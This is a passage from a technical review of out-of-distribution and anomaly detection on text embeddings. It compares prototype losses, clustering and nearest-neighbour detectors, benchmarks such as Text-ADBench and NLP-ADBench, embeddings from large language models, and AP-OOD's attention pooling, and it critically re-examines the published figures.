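The losses above compare texts with each other, so they depend on which texts happen to be in the batch or the queue. Prototype methods compare each example with one vector per class instead. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, introduced CIDER, which they tested on images. It has a prototype μ_c of length one for each of C classes, and minimises the sum of two losses, with twice as much weight on the first:

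compactness: −log( exp(z · μ_c/τ) / Σ_j exp(z · μ_j/τ) ), averaged over the training examples, where c is the class of z

dispersion: (1/C) Σ_i log( (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i · μ_j/τ) ).

The first loss moves each embedding towards the prototype of its class, and the second moves the prototypes apart. After each training example, CIDER also shifts the prototype of that example's class slightly towards the new embedding and rescales the prototype to length one. Ming and colleagues reason that OOD images tend to fall between known classes, as a fox might between cats and dogs, so wider gaps should make them easier to detect.

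With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, k-NN missed 46.9% of OOD images after CIDER training, compared with 60.2% after supervised contrastive training. The average AUROC rose by only 1.5 points, to 87.7%, and AUROC on photographs of places fell from 77.6% to 73.4%.

In *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Zou, Wan and colleagues point out that CIDER can get stuck with prototypes that are not as far apart as possible. For K classes, the total squared distance between prototypes is greatest when every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), a value that fine-tuned newsgroup embeddings nearly reach. Their successor to CIDER, DHE, first moves the prototypes towards this arrangement, then fixes them and trains the network to place each image near its class prototype.

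On CIFAR-100, replacing CIDER with DHE reduced the miss rate of k-NN from 48.9% to 43.5% and that of the Mahalanobis distance from 49.4% to 44.6%. DHE also took 62% less time per training epoch because it doesn't keep updating the prototypes. The ideal arrangement of K classes requires at least K − 1 dimensions, so the 150 intents of CLINC150 need at least 149. Text embeddings with 768 dimensions meet this requirement, but the 128-dimensional embeddings that DHE uses for images would not.

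Zou and colleagues support the method with a theorem that the share of missed OOD examples is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between them. That ratio doesn't depend on where the OOD examples lie, so the result can't hold for every kind of OOD data. Uppaal and colleagues provide a counterexample from text, in which they used supervised contrastive training on long film reviews. Between the first and the tenth epoch, the angle between the two class means grew from 136 to 168 degrees, and the average angle between a review and its class mean shrank from 19 to 4 degrees. The ratio in the theorem fell to about a fifth, but the share of OOD short reviews that k-NN missed rose from 60.0% to 82.4%. The short reviews express the same two opinions as the long ones, so an encoder that gets better at sorting reviews by opinion can pull both kinds into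 the same two clusters.

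## The same detectors on three kinds of text embedding

Comparing the effect of the embedding with that of the detector requires varying both on the same data, as Gulati and colleagues did with 20 Newsgroups in 2024. They ran the same detectors on embeddings from one sentence encoder in three states: as released, fine-tuned with cross-entropy, and fine-tuned with the margin-based contrastive loss of Zhou and colleagues.

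They used a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the 20 groups as ID, so every test is a new-class shift, which fine-tuning usually makes easier to detect. They also removed headers, signatures and quoted replies, which might otherwise have revealed the group.

### An encoder that had already learned to compare sentences

The encoder, all-distilroberta-v1, has 82 million parameters. Both it and the RoBERTa encoder in the earlier experiments are called "pretrained", but the RoBERTa encoder had only learned to fill in hidden words. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, encoders in the all-distilroberta-v1 family were trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. The model's own page, Sentence Transformers' *all-distilroberta-v1*, lists sources such as Stack Exchange, Yahoo Answers and WikiHow.

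Hugging Face's *Train a Sentence Embedding Model with 1 Billion Training Pairs* describes the method. Each pair (a_i, p_i) has related meanings, such as a question and its answer, and the other texts p_j in the batch serve as wrong answers. The loss for a pair is

−log( exp(20 · sim(a_i, p_i)) / Σ_j exp(20 · sim(a_i, p_j)) ),

where sim is usually the cosine similarity. The factor of 20 makes small differences count. If a question has a similarity of 0.7 to its own answer and 0.5 to the only other text, the fraction is 98% with the factor and 55% without it.

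The developers also put many pairs from the same dataset into each batch, so that the encoder would learn to separate texts on similar topics, such as a question about the capital of France and one about the capital of the US. A detector needs a similar ability to detect a new-class shift, so fine-tuning might have helped even more if Gulati and colleagues had started from plain RoBERTa.

### Changing the embedding and changing the detector

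The table gives AUROC with half of the newsgroups as ID, from the version of the paper published in November 2024.

| Detector | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Margin-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 69.1% | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| k-means | 68.6% | 78.9% | 78.2% |
| NNK-Means | 72.5% | 79.0% | 77.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 71.3% | 74.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of k-NN, k-means and NNK-Means (the soft clustering method) by 6.5 to 10.3 points. On the same embedding, the three detectors differed by at most 3.9 points. Results were similar for the other shares of ID classes.

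| Groups used as ID | Gain from fine-tuning, k-NN | Gain, k-means | Gain, NNK-Means | Largest gap between the three, pretrained | Largest gap, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.9 | 14.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 14.7 | 15.8 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

At every share of ID groups, even the smallest gain from fine-tuning was larger than the largest gap between the three detectors. But these detectors are similar, since they all measure how well nearby training texts or centres match the input. If the Mahalanobis distance is included, the choice of detector matters about as much as the embedding. On the pretrained embedding with half of the groups as ID, replacing the Mahalanobis distance with NNK-Means adds 13.7 points, more than fine-tuning adds to any of the other three detectors. The choice of detector can matter even more when the reference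 data contain anomalies. On the spam messages that Cao and colleagues tested, two detectors differed by 56 points on the same vectors.

The number of centres that worked best may help explain why the three detectors become so similar after fine-tuning. On the pretrained embedding, k-means worked best with 4,000 centres (the largest number tried) for about 7,500 ID posts, or roughly two posts per centre. On the fine-tuned embedding, it worked best with 500, or about 15 posts per centre. Fine-tuning draws posts from the same group together, so a centre that represents 15 of them is about as useful as the nearest single post. In the pretrained embedding, the posts are probably more scattered, and a mixture of several centres can cover the gaps between them better than one centre.

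K-NN and k-means don't use labels when they score a text, but the fine-tuned encoder was trained with them. Only the pretrained column therefore applies to a designer without labels, and in that column k-NN and NNK-Means differ by a few points.

### Margin training did not beat ordinary fine-tuning

With k-NN, k-means and NNK-Means, the margin-trained embedding had a lower AUROC than the fine-tuned one at all three shares of ID groups, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance did better with margin training when half of the groups were ID, but worse at the other two shares.

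In their July 2024 preprint, Gulati and colleagues reported slightly different results. With half of the groups as ID, the fine-tuned embedding gave AUROCs of 81.4% for k-NN, 81.9% for k-means and 81.0% for NNK-Means. Margin training had an advantage when a quarter were ID. In the published version, that advantage is gone, and the numbers have changed for the fine-tuned embedding but not for the other two. The paper doesn't explain the change.

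Small batches may have made margin training less effective, as they may have for Uppaal and colleagues. Gulati and colleagues also fine-tuned with batches of four. If they used this size for the margin loss, about half of the batches drawn from ten groups would have had no pair to set the margin with.

K-NN did not fail on margin-trained embeddings as it had in the tests by Uppaal and colleagues, and it outperformed the Mahalanobis distance. However, that earlier failure was much clearer in FPR95 than in AUROC, and Gulati and colleagues report only AUROC for the margin-trained encoder.

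### Fine-tuned results on four datasets

Gulati and colleagues tested the fine-tuned encoder on three more datasets. All columns except the last give AUROC.

| ID data | k-NN | k-means | NNK-Means | Mahalanobis | Energy | FPR95, k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, 25% of classes | 84.7% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 50.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups, 50% | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 71.3% | 75.9% | 70.6% |
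| 20 Newsgroups, 75% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 75.9% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Banking77, 25% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 88.8% | 32.1% |
| Banking77, 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 25.3% |
| Banking77, 75% | 88.8% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 45.9% |
| CLINC150 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 10.9% |
| AG News, 50% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 83.4% | 79.9% | 46.5% |
| AG News, 75% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 92.1% | 86.7% | 31.7% |

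K-NN, k-means and NNK-Means are within a point of each other in every row, while scores differ by up to 19 points between rows. The Mahalanobis distance is four to eight points behind k-NN on newsgroups but within 1.5 points of it everywhere else. K-NN beats the energy score in eight of the nine rows.

The last column, FPR95, is the share of OOD texts that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID texts. Gulati and colleagues describe it as the share of ID texts flagged by mistake, but that doesn't match their numbers. The CLINC150 test set has 4,500 ID requests and 1,000 OOD ones. The FPR95 of k-NN is 10.90%, which is 109 of the 1,000 OOD requests, whereas no whole number out of 4,500 gives 10.90%.

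The AUPR results also conflict with the paper's statement that OOD texts are the positive class. When a quarter of the newsgroups are ID, about three-quarters of the test posts are OOD, so flagging posts at random would give an AUPR of about 75%. K-NN has an AUPR of only 55.5% in this setting despite an AUROC of 84.7%, which is possible only if the ID posts are the positive class.

Newsgroups are difficult by either measure of error. With half of the groups as ID, the detector misses about 70% of the posts from unseen groups, even though its AUROC of 79% sounds moderately good.

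One reason is that some newsgroups are near-duplicates, such as those for PC hardware and Mac hardware. If one of two such groups is OOD, the chance that the other is ID is 5/19, or 26%, when a quarter of the groups are ID, 53% when half are, and 79% when three-quarters are. This fits the rise in FPR95 from 50.9% to 82.5%, but not the AUROC of k-NN, which rises when the share of ID groups goes from half to three-quarters.

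The 75% column for newsgroups may contain an error. All seven of its non-zero ± values, which give the variation between runs, are the same as those in the 50% column. At least some of them are probably copies, so this column deserves less trust than the others.

Another problem with AG News is that it has only four topics. With half of them as ID, there are six possible splits, and the AUROC depends on which one was randomly chosen. The improvement from about 84% to 93% when a third topic becomes ID may therefore be due more to which topic remains OOD than to the number of ID topics.

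### Why k-NN and k-means tie on Banking77

To two decimals, k-NN and k-means have the same AUROC on Banking77 when 25% or 50% of the intents are ID. The table of settings confirms the reason given earlier, that k-means had nearly as many centres as there were training questions. In the 25% setting, k-NN missed 32.07% of OOD questions and k-means missed 32.01%, a difference of one or two questions out of 2,320. The detectors had also tied in the preprint, at 93.21% and 92.34% in the two settings, before the fine-tuned results changed.

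With 75% of the intents as ID, k-means used 1,000 centres for about 6,750 questions. The detectors no longer tied exactly, with an AUROC of 88.84% for k-NN and 88.60% for k-means.

K-means can also nearly match k-NN with far fewer centres. On CLINC150, where each centre represented seven or eight requests on average, k-means had an AUROC of 97.88%, compared with 97.89% for k-NN. This is probably because requests with the same intent lie close together, so averaging a few of them loses very little information.

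### Unequal tuning and missing variation

Gulati and colleagues fixed k at 1 for k-NN but used OOD examples to tune the number of centres for the clustering methods. For the version of NNK-Means with an entropy term, they also tuned the strength of the penalty. Lee and Kang's results suggest that tuning a single setting this way can add about a point, which is more than most of the gaps between these detectors on fine-tuned embeddings.

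Tuning is less likely to explain NNK-Means's lead on pretrained newsgroup embeddings. K-means could also tune its number of centres there, and it was still slightly behind k-NN at all three shares. However, a larger k might have improved k-NN, since averaging over more neighbours in a scattered embedding makes the score less dependent on stray posts.

Small gaps are also hard to interpret because the paper reports too little variation. Its results are averages over five random seeds, yet k-NN, the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score all show ±0.00 in every fine-tuned setting. Five separately fine-tuned encoders are unlikely to give identical results, so Gulati and colleagues probably fine-tuned one encoder on one choice of classes for each setting, and the seeds changed only the random parts of the detectors, such as the starting centres.

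In that case, the ± values don't show how much the results depend on the fine-tuning run or on which classes are ID. As a rough guide, between the two versions of the paper, the AUROC of k-NN with half of the classes as ID fell by 2.6 points on newsgroups and rose by 2.7 on Banking77. Both changes are larger than any gap between k-NN, k-means and NNK-Means on fine-tuned embeddings. The gains of 6.5 points or more from fine-tuning are more convincing, especially since they appear at all three shares of ID classes, but each of those comparisons probably also uses only one fine-tuned encoder.

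### Where the claims go beyond the results

The abstract of Gulati and colleagues' paper reports that NNK-Means leads by up to 4 AUROC points on four benchmarks. A lead that large appears only on 20 Newsgroups with the pretrained encoder. On fine-tuned embeddings, some version of NNK-Means has the highest AUROC in five of the seven settings on 20 Newsgroups, Banking77 and CLINC150, but by only 0.09 to 0.53 points. On AG News with half of the topics as ID, the lead is 2.6 points, but only for the class-wise version with the entropy term.

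Gulati and colleagues also write that their method outperforms all baselines on other embeddings. The claim holds for the pretrained encoder but not for the margin-trained one.

| Margin-trained, AUROC | 25% of groups | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 80.3% | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| NNK-Means | 80.3% | 77.7% | 79.1% |
| NNK-Means with entropy term | 80.2% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Class-wise NNK-Means with entropy term | 80.5% | 78.4% | 79.6% |

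At every share, k-means beats both versions of NNK-Means that ignore labels, although it beats the plain version by only 0.05 points at 25%. The class-wise version with the entropy term slightly beats k-means at 25% and 50%, but k-means has the highest AUROC of any detector at 75%.

The results give some support to the claim that NNK-Means uses labels better than k-means, but less than it seems. Gulati and colleagues report that labels helped NNK-Means in 71% of settings. That figure matches the table if one compares the better of the two class-wise versions with the better of the two label-blind ones. Labels helped plain NNK-Means in three of seven settings, the same number as for k-means. They helped the version with the entropy term in six, though often by a small fraction of a point.

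### Advertisements in the wrong group

Some of the errors on newsgroups come from the labels, which record the group someone posted to, even when the post is about something else. One of the OOD science posts that landed near misc.forsale, the ID group for advertisements, came from the medicine group. It offered isolation amplifier boards for recording brain and heart signals, "like new and guaranteed good", at $20 each. Its reconstruction error was 0.20, compared with 0.17 for a genuine advertisement for a carburettor.

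The electronics group contained similar cases. One person wanted to buy an old copy of a discontinued product, and another offered a sample of a magazine for a dollar. These posts are labelled OOD, so accepting them counts as a mistake, but it is reasonable for a detector based on meaning to treat them as advertisements.

A better embedding wouldn't necessarily remove these errors. An encoder that represented the purpose of a post more accurately might move the amplifier advertisement even closer to misc.forsale. An encoder that separated posts by subject might keep it among the medical posts, but could scatter the real advertisements for modems, car parts and beekeeping equipment. Gulati and colleagues show only a few such errors, so posts like these may account for a small part of the 70% that the detector misses. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of the missed posts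 and count how many would fit an ID group.

The same question arises for a bank, where a customer's message to the mortgage team about a lost card may be stored under the label "mortgage". The threshold should depend on whether the chatbot can answer the message, and the label is only a rough guide to that.

### A 2026 detector on an encoder without fine-tuning

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* returned to k-means in July 2026. It uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a 22-million-parameter encoder from the same family as all-distilroberta-v1, with no further training. The method normalises the embeddings and gives each known intent two k-means centres. Around each centre it draws a boundary with radius

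r = μ + λσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from that cluster's training requests to the centre. Distances are rescaled by the variance of each coordinate within the cluster. The detector divides the distance to every centre by that centre's radius, and flags a request if even the smallest ratio is above 1.

λ is 0.5 for CLINC150, and 1 for Banking77 and a set of StackOverflow questions. If the distances in a cluster were normally distributed, about 31% of its training requests would lie outside the radius at λ = 0.5, and 16% at λ = 1. Some of these would fall inside another cluster's boundary and be accepted, but the false-alarm rate could still be well above the usual 5%.

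The paper reports that its method has the best F1 scores for OOD requests in every setting, between 0.85% and 17.12% above the other methods. These include the nearest-neighbour contrastive method of Zhou, Liu and Qiu, which trains its encoder on the known intents. But the main comparison changes both the encoder and the detector, so it can't show which made the difference. Running k-NN on the same MiniLM embeddings would separate their effects.

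Every method's F1 score falls as the share of known intents rises, which the paper attributes to greater overlap in meaning between known and OOD requests. Part of the fall would happen anyway, because OOD requests become rarer in the test set. A detector that catches 90% of OOD requests and wrongly flags 10% of ID ones has an F1 score of 93% when three-quarters of the requests are OOD, and 82% when a quarter are. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases.

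## Embeddings from large language models and general-purpose text encoders

Embeddings can also come from language models with billions of parameters, or from general-purpose encoders that companies such as OpenAI offer as a service. A detector uses these vectors like any others, once a model's token vectors have been reduced to one vector per text.

### One vector from many

In BERT and RoBERTa, each token's vector depends on every token in the text, so the vector of the special first token can represent the whole text. In most large language models, such as Meta's LLaMA, a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's vector reflects the whole text. But training shapes that vector to predict the next word rather than to summarise the text.

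Averaging the token vectors uses every token, but it can hide an unusual one. Suppose one coordinate is close to 0 for ordinary banking words and 5 for a word that bank customers never use. In a message of 20 tokens with one such word, the average is about 5/20 = 0.25. If the averages of ordinary messages typically vary by 0.3, this message looks normal. In a message of five tokens, the same word would raise the average to about 1 and stand out. The effect is somewhat weaker in real models, because an odd word also changes the vectors of the words around it.

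Dedicated embedding models come with a pooling method already chosen, and they are trained to produce vectors for comparing texts, usually with a contrastive loss. OpenAI's embedding models return only the finished vector, so users can't try another pooling method.

The choice of layer also affects detection. The last layer of a language model feeds directly into the next-word prediction, while earlier layers keep more information about the words themselves. In the RoBERTa tests by Chen and colleagues, including the first layer in the average improved detection of new classes but worsened detection of domain shifts. An encoder–decoder model reads a text with its encoder and writes with its decoder, so the designer also has to choose which of the two supplies the vectors. In *AP-OOD*'s tests on a news summariser, switching from the encoder's vectors to the decoder's cut the share of OOD texts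 that k-NN missed from 60.6% to 39.0%, but slightly raised the share that the Mahalanobis distance missed, from 39.7% to 41.5%.

### Text-ADBench

In Text-ADBench, Xiao and Fan compared pooling methods by running ten detectors on 33 embeddings of each dataset. They used BERT, three OpenAI models, GloVe (an older method that gives each word a fixed vector), and LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, with seven or eight billion parameters each. Another group had already adapted the last three into text encoders, so that each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. Each of these encoders has three versions. All were trained to fill in hidden words, and two were then trained contrastively, one without labels and the other on labelled pairs.

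The table gives AUROC, averaged over the ten detectors and 12 tasks.

| Model | Training | Last token | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | Hidden words | 60.7% | 62.7% |
| LLaMA-2 | Contrastive, no labels | 79.8% | 73.9% |
| LLaMA-2 | Contrastive, labelled pairs | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| LLaMA-3 | Hidden words | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| LLaMA-3 | Contrastive, no labels | 68.3% | 71.3% |
| LLaMA-3 | Contrastive, labelled pairs | 79.2% | 80.8% |
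| Mistral | Hidden words | 76.2% | 71.4% |
| Mistral | Contrastive, no labels | 76.3% | 69.1% |
| Mistral | Contrastive, labelled pairs | 79.3% | 76.3% |

Using the last token gave better results than averaging in six of the nine rows. After training on labelled pairs, the two methods were within three points of each other, so the choice of pooling matters less for an encoder that has learned to compare texts. A weighted average gave nearly the same results as a plain one. For BERT, averaging did better than using the first token, 67.7% to 63.5%.

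### A different task from protecting a classifier

The 12 tasks come from eight datasets, and in each task the detector is trained only on normal texts. In the newsgroups task, 19 groups are normal and the advertisements in misc.forsale are the anomalies. Five tasks use DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries, with one category as normal and four others as anomalies. The Enron task treats e-mails from two busy accounts as normal and e-mails from accounts with a single message as anomalies.

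The film-review tasks show how anomaly detection differs from OOD detection for a classifier. In these tasks, positive reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalies. A sentiment classifier is supposed to handle both, so an OOD detector that flagged every negative review would be useless for it. Anomaly detection involves no classifier, so there are no logits for a softmax or energy score and no class labels for fine-tuning the encoder. The results therefore apply to detectors that use no class labels, on embeddings not adapted to the ID data.

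With that limit, the newsgroups task is close to a new-class shift. It was hard, and even the best embedding averaged only 72.0% across detectors. That embedding, the last token of Mistral trained to predict hidden words, also had the lowest average of all 33 on the long film reviews, 43.7%, so no embedding was best on every task.

### Does the embedding matter more than the detector?

Xiao and Fan find no advantage for deep detectors over simple ones, and conclude that detection depends largely on the quality of the embedding. Three of their detectors train a neural network on the embeddings. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each vector, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. Deep SVDD maps normal texts into a small sphere and scores each text by its distance from the centre. DPAD learns a lower-dimensional space and uses k-NN there. The next table gives AUROC for these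 three detectors and four simpler ones, averaged over the 12 tasks.

| Detector | All 33 embeddings | Best embedding for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (deep) | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| LOF | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| k-NN | 77.7% | 90.7% |
| DPAD (deep) | 75.1% | 87.3% |
| One-class SVM | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Deep SVDD (deep) | 70.1% | 85.0% |
| ECOD (extreme values per coordinate) | 63.1% | 80.9% |

Xiao and Fan state that k-NN performs best on average, based on its lead in the last column. But the results in that column use the best of 33 embeddings, chosen using the test results, which a designer without labelled anomalies can't do. Averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder scores about a point higher than k-NN. LOF also scores higher than k-NN, by a smaller margin, although it did worse than k-NN in earlier tests. The safer conclusion is that these three detectors are about equally good,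 and that the extra training a deep detector needs improves results little.

There is modest evidence that the choice of embedding matters more than the choice of detector. The embeddings range from 60.7% to 80.8% when averaged over detectors, a spread of 20 points, while the ten detectors range from 63.1% to 78.9% when averaged over embeddings, a spread of 16. Some of this difference may only reflect the larger number of embeddings, since the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of candidates. Five of the 12 tasks come from DBpedia, so that collection strongly influences every average.

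Xiao and Fan also found that, within each dataset, multiplying one number per embedding by one number per detector roughly reproduces every AUROC. With half of the newsgroup results hidden, this product predicted them with an average error of 3.5%, in two seconds instead of the 85 minutes that running the detectors took. This is useful for ruling out poor combinations, but 3.5% of an AUROC near 57% is two points, as large as many of the gaps between good detectors. The low error also doesn't show that embeddings and detectors never interact, because such a product fits any table of similar positive numbers fairly well.

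Another option is to prompt a language model for an anomaly score instead of using embeddings. In a smaller test, Xiao and Fan gave Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B 100 normal texts and prompted them to score new texts ten at a time. Their average AUROCs were 55.9% and 54.6%, compared with 79.2% and 76.8% for k-NN on embeddings from the same two model families. On short film reviews, however, prompting reached 82.1% and 80.9%, while k-NN was near chance. A language model can identify a negative review even if its embedding lies among those of positive reviews. Llama-3 scored exactly 50.00% on three datasets, which suggests that it gave every text the same score. Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what prompting could achieve with a model from 2026.

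### NLP-ADBench and the case for a neural detector

The choice of detector mattered more in an earlier benchmark, *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). Li, Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on embeddings from BERT and from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and three methods that work directly on text. They used eight datasets and, like Xiao and Fan, trained only on normal texts. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the datasets.

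| Detector | BERT | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | 68.8% | 86.3% |
| LOF | 68.9% | 82.0% |
| Autoencoder | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| ECOD | 59.2% | 69.2% |
| Deep SVDD | 56.0% | 51.6% |

LUNAR is a neural network that learns to score an input from the distances to its nearest neighbours. With OpenAI embeddings, it beat LOF on seven of the eight datasets, including by 20 points on a collection of texts labelled by emotion. This qualifies the finding that deep detectors have no advantage, though the other two neural detectors in the table did worse than LOF. A network seems to help most when it starts from neighbour distances, but the benchmark doesn't include plain k-NN, the natural comparison.

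On the OpenAI embeddings, the detectors in the table differ by up to 35 points, while switching from BERT to OpenAI embeddings improved LUNAR by 18 points and LOF by 13. Whether the embedding matters more than the detector therefore depends on how many weak detectors a benchmark includes. For a designer who has chosen a good neighbour-based detector, the embedding is the larger remaining choice.

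Li and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the length of OpenAI's vectors, which have 3,072 dimensions compared with BERT's 768, but the two models also differ in size and training. The results in Text-ADBench make vector length an unlikely explanation. The hidden-word version of LLaMA-2 has 4,096 dimensions and did worse than BERT's averaged embedding, while OpenAI's older ada model, with 1,536, did as well as its large model.

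The two benchmarks give conflicting results on text-message spam. In NLP-ADBench, the best method was DATE, which trains a transformer on the normal texts to detect replaced words. It scored 94.0%, compared with 71.9% for LUNAR on OpenAI embeddings. Li and colleagues point out that spam contains obvious surface clues, such as phone numbers and odd formatting, which suit a method that examines individual tokens. But in Text-ADBench, DATE scored only 72.9%, while the ten detectors averaged 91.4% on the last-token embedding from LLaMA-2 trained on labelled pairs and 65.4% on the embedding from OpenAI's large model. The weakness on spam therefore seems specific to OpenAI's embeddings rather than common to all embeddings.

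Individual numbers in NLP-ADBench may be unreliable. For example, on each of two datasets, the SO-GAAL detector has the same AUROC to four digits with BERT and OpenAI embeddings, which is probably a copying error.

### LLaMA and the cosine distance

Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested large language models on OOD detection in 2023. They took the last token's vector from four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their cosine score was the same nearest-neighbour score that Zhou and colleagues used in 2021.

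Without fine-tuning, the cosine score and the Mahalanobis distance both missed less than 1% of OOD texts when those texts came from a different domain than the ID texts, which were newsgroup posts or short film reviews. New classes were harder to detect. Liu and colleagues tested this with the banking and travel intents from CLINC150, treating half of the intents in each domain as ID. The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD requests missed.

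| LLaMA model | Banking, cosine | Banking, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 58.7% | 56.8% | 73.8% | 68.0% |
| 13B | 51.4% | 40.8% | 73.0% | 48.5% |
| 30B | 42.4% | 47.2% | 52.3% | 45.8% |
| 65B | 20.0% | 25.5% | 7.6% | 18.2% |

The largest model missed far fewer requests than the smallest. Fine-tuning a smaller model could achieve most of the same improvement. After training on all the banking data, the 7B model missed 14.7% of requests with the cosine score. Reducing the 7B model's numerical precision to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, lowered its cosine AUROC on film reviews from 99.0% to 96.0%, while 16-bit precision had almost no effect.

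Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the cosine score in ten of Liu and colleagues' 16 comparisons, and the cosine score was higher in five. These results don't support their conclusion that the simple cosine score outperforms the other detectors. The cosine score's advantage appears when data is scarce. With one training example per class, its AUROC was between 90.5% and 99.1% on the four ID datasets, while the Mahalanobis distance stayed at 50% because a single example gives no information about how much a class varies.

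### Isotropy

Liu and colleagues explain the success of the cosine score by the shape of the embeddings. A set of embeddings is isotropic if it spreads evenly in all directions, and anisotropic if it lies in a narrow cone. They measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between different texts:

anisotropy = |Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(z_i, z_j)| / (n² − n).

The average cosine similarity between embeddings is close to 0 for evenly spread vectors and 1 if they all point the same way. On CLINC150, it was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large, an angle of about 2 degrees between embeddings, and 0.47 for LLaMA-7B, or about 62 degrees. LLaMA's embeddings are therefore much more isotropic than RoBERTa's, but still far from evenly spread.

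The cosine score can still detect OOD text when embeddings lie in a narrow cone and nearly all similarities are close to 1, because detection depends on the order of the scores, which a narrow cone can preserve. Suppose a training text is at (10, 1), an ID input at (10, 1.2) and an OOD input at (10, −1). Their shared first coordinate keeps them in a narrow cone. The similarity to the training text is 0.9998 for the ID input and 0.980 for the OOD input, so a threshold of 0.99 separates them. The cone makes detection worse only if irrelevant variation is as large as these small differences.

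The evidence on whether anisotropy hurts the cosine score is mixed. With short film reviews as ID, the cosine score on pretrained RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 91.9%, five points below the Mahalanobis distance, whereas on LLaMA-7B both scores were about 99%. This pattern would be expected if anisotropy hurt the cosine score, because the Mahalanobis distance subtracts a mean and rescales every direction, which largely cancels the effect of anisotropy. With newsgroup posts as ID, however, the cosine score reached 99.8% on both models. The results of Uppaal and colleagues suggested that a tight cluster of newsgroup posts can even help detection.

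Liu and colleagues also attribute RoBERTa's mistakes on banking intents to anisotropy, such as accepting most questions about bills when the in-distribution class was questions about an account balance. This explanation is less convincing because the test used a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and fine-tuning pushes classes far apart. RoBERTa also trailed LLaMA by 14 points with the Mahalanobis distance, which should be much less sensitive to anisotropy. LLaMA-7B is about 20 times as large and was trained on far more text, so it may represent the difference between a balance and a bill better.

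Text-ADBench provides indirect evidence against isotropy as the main factor. Contrastive training should make embeddings more isotropic, because it pushes unrelated texts apart, but its effect on detection differed between models. Training without labels raised the average AUROC of LLaMA-2's last-token embeddings by 19 points, left Mistral's unchanged and lowered LLaMA-3's by seven. A more direct test would be to subtract the mean from RoBERTa's embeddings, which removes most of their anisotropy without changing the model, and then recompute the cosine score.

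### Replacing the average with attention

*AP-OOD* (2026) deals with the problem that averaging can hide unusual tokens. Its method, also called AP-OOD, starts from the Mahalanobis distance between a text's average vector z̄ and the training mean μ, written as a sum over directions w_j:

d² = Σ_j (w_jᵀz̄ − w_jᵀμ)².

This equals the usual formula when the directions satisfy Σ w_j w_jᵀ = S⁻¹, where S is the covariance matrix. AP-OOD then replaces the single average with a different weighted average for each direction. For direction j, token s with vector z_s gets the weight

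a_s = exp(β w_jᵀz_s) / Σ_t exp(β w_jᵀz_t),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the text. The method computes the training mean for that direction in the same way, over the tokens of all the training texts together. Setting β to 0 gives every token the same weight, and a larger β gives more weight to tokens that extend further along w_j.

In the earlier message, 19 tokens were at 0 and one was at 5. With w = 1, the weighted average depends on β as follows.

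| β | Weight on the odd token | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.95 |
| 1 | 89% | 4.43 |

A token at −5 would get almost no weight, so detecting it requires another direction that points the opposite way. If β is too large, a single token determines the score, and an ordinary message with one rare word looks OOD.

The method learns the directions from ID texts alone while the language model stays fixed. It minimises the average d² of the training texts minus Σ log ‖w_j‖². Without the log term, every w_j, and therefore every distance, would shrink to zero. With β = 0 and a fixed direction along which the ID averages have variance v, the best squared length of w_j is 1/v. Directions in which ID texts vary little therefore count more, as in the Mahalanobis distance. The full version gives each direction several vectors for choosing tokens,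 but the principle is the same.

### Summarisation and translation

The largest improvement came with PEGASUS, a summariser trained on the XSUM collection of BBC news articles. The table shows FPR95 for detection using the encoder's vectors. Here, FPR95 is the share of OOD articles, posts and dialogues that the detector misses.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publications) | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues | Average |
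|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% | 60.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

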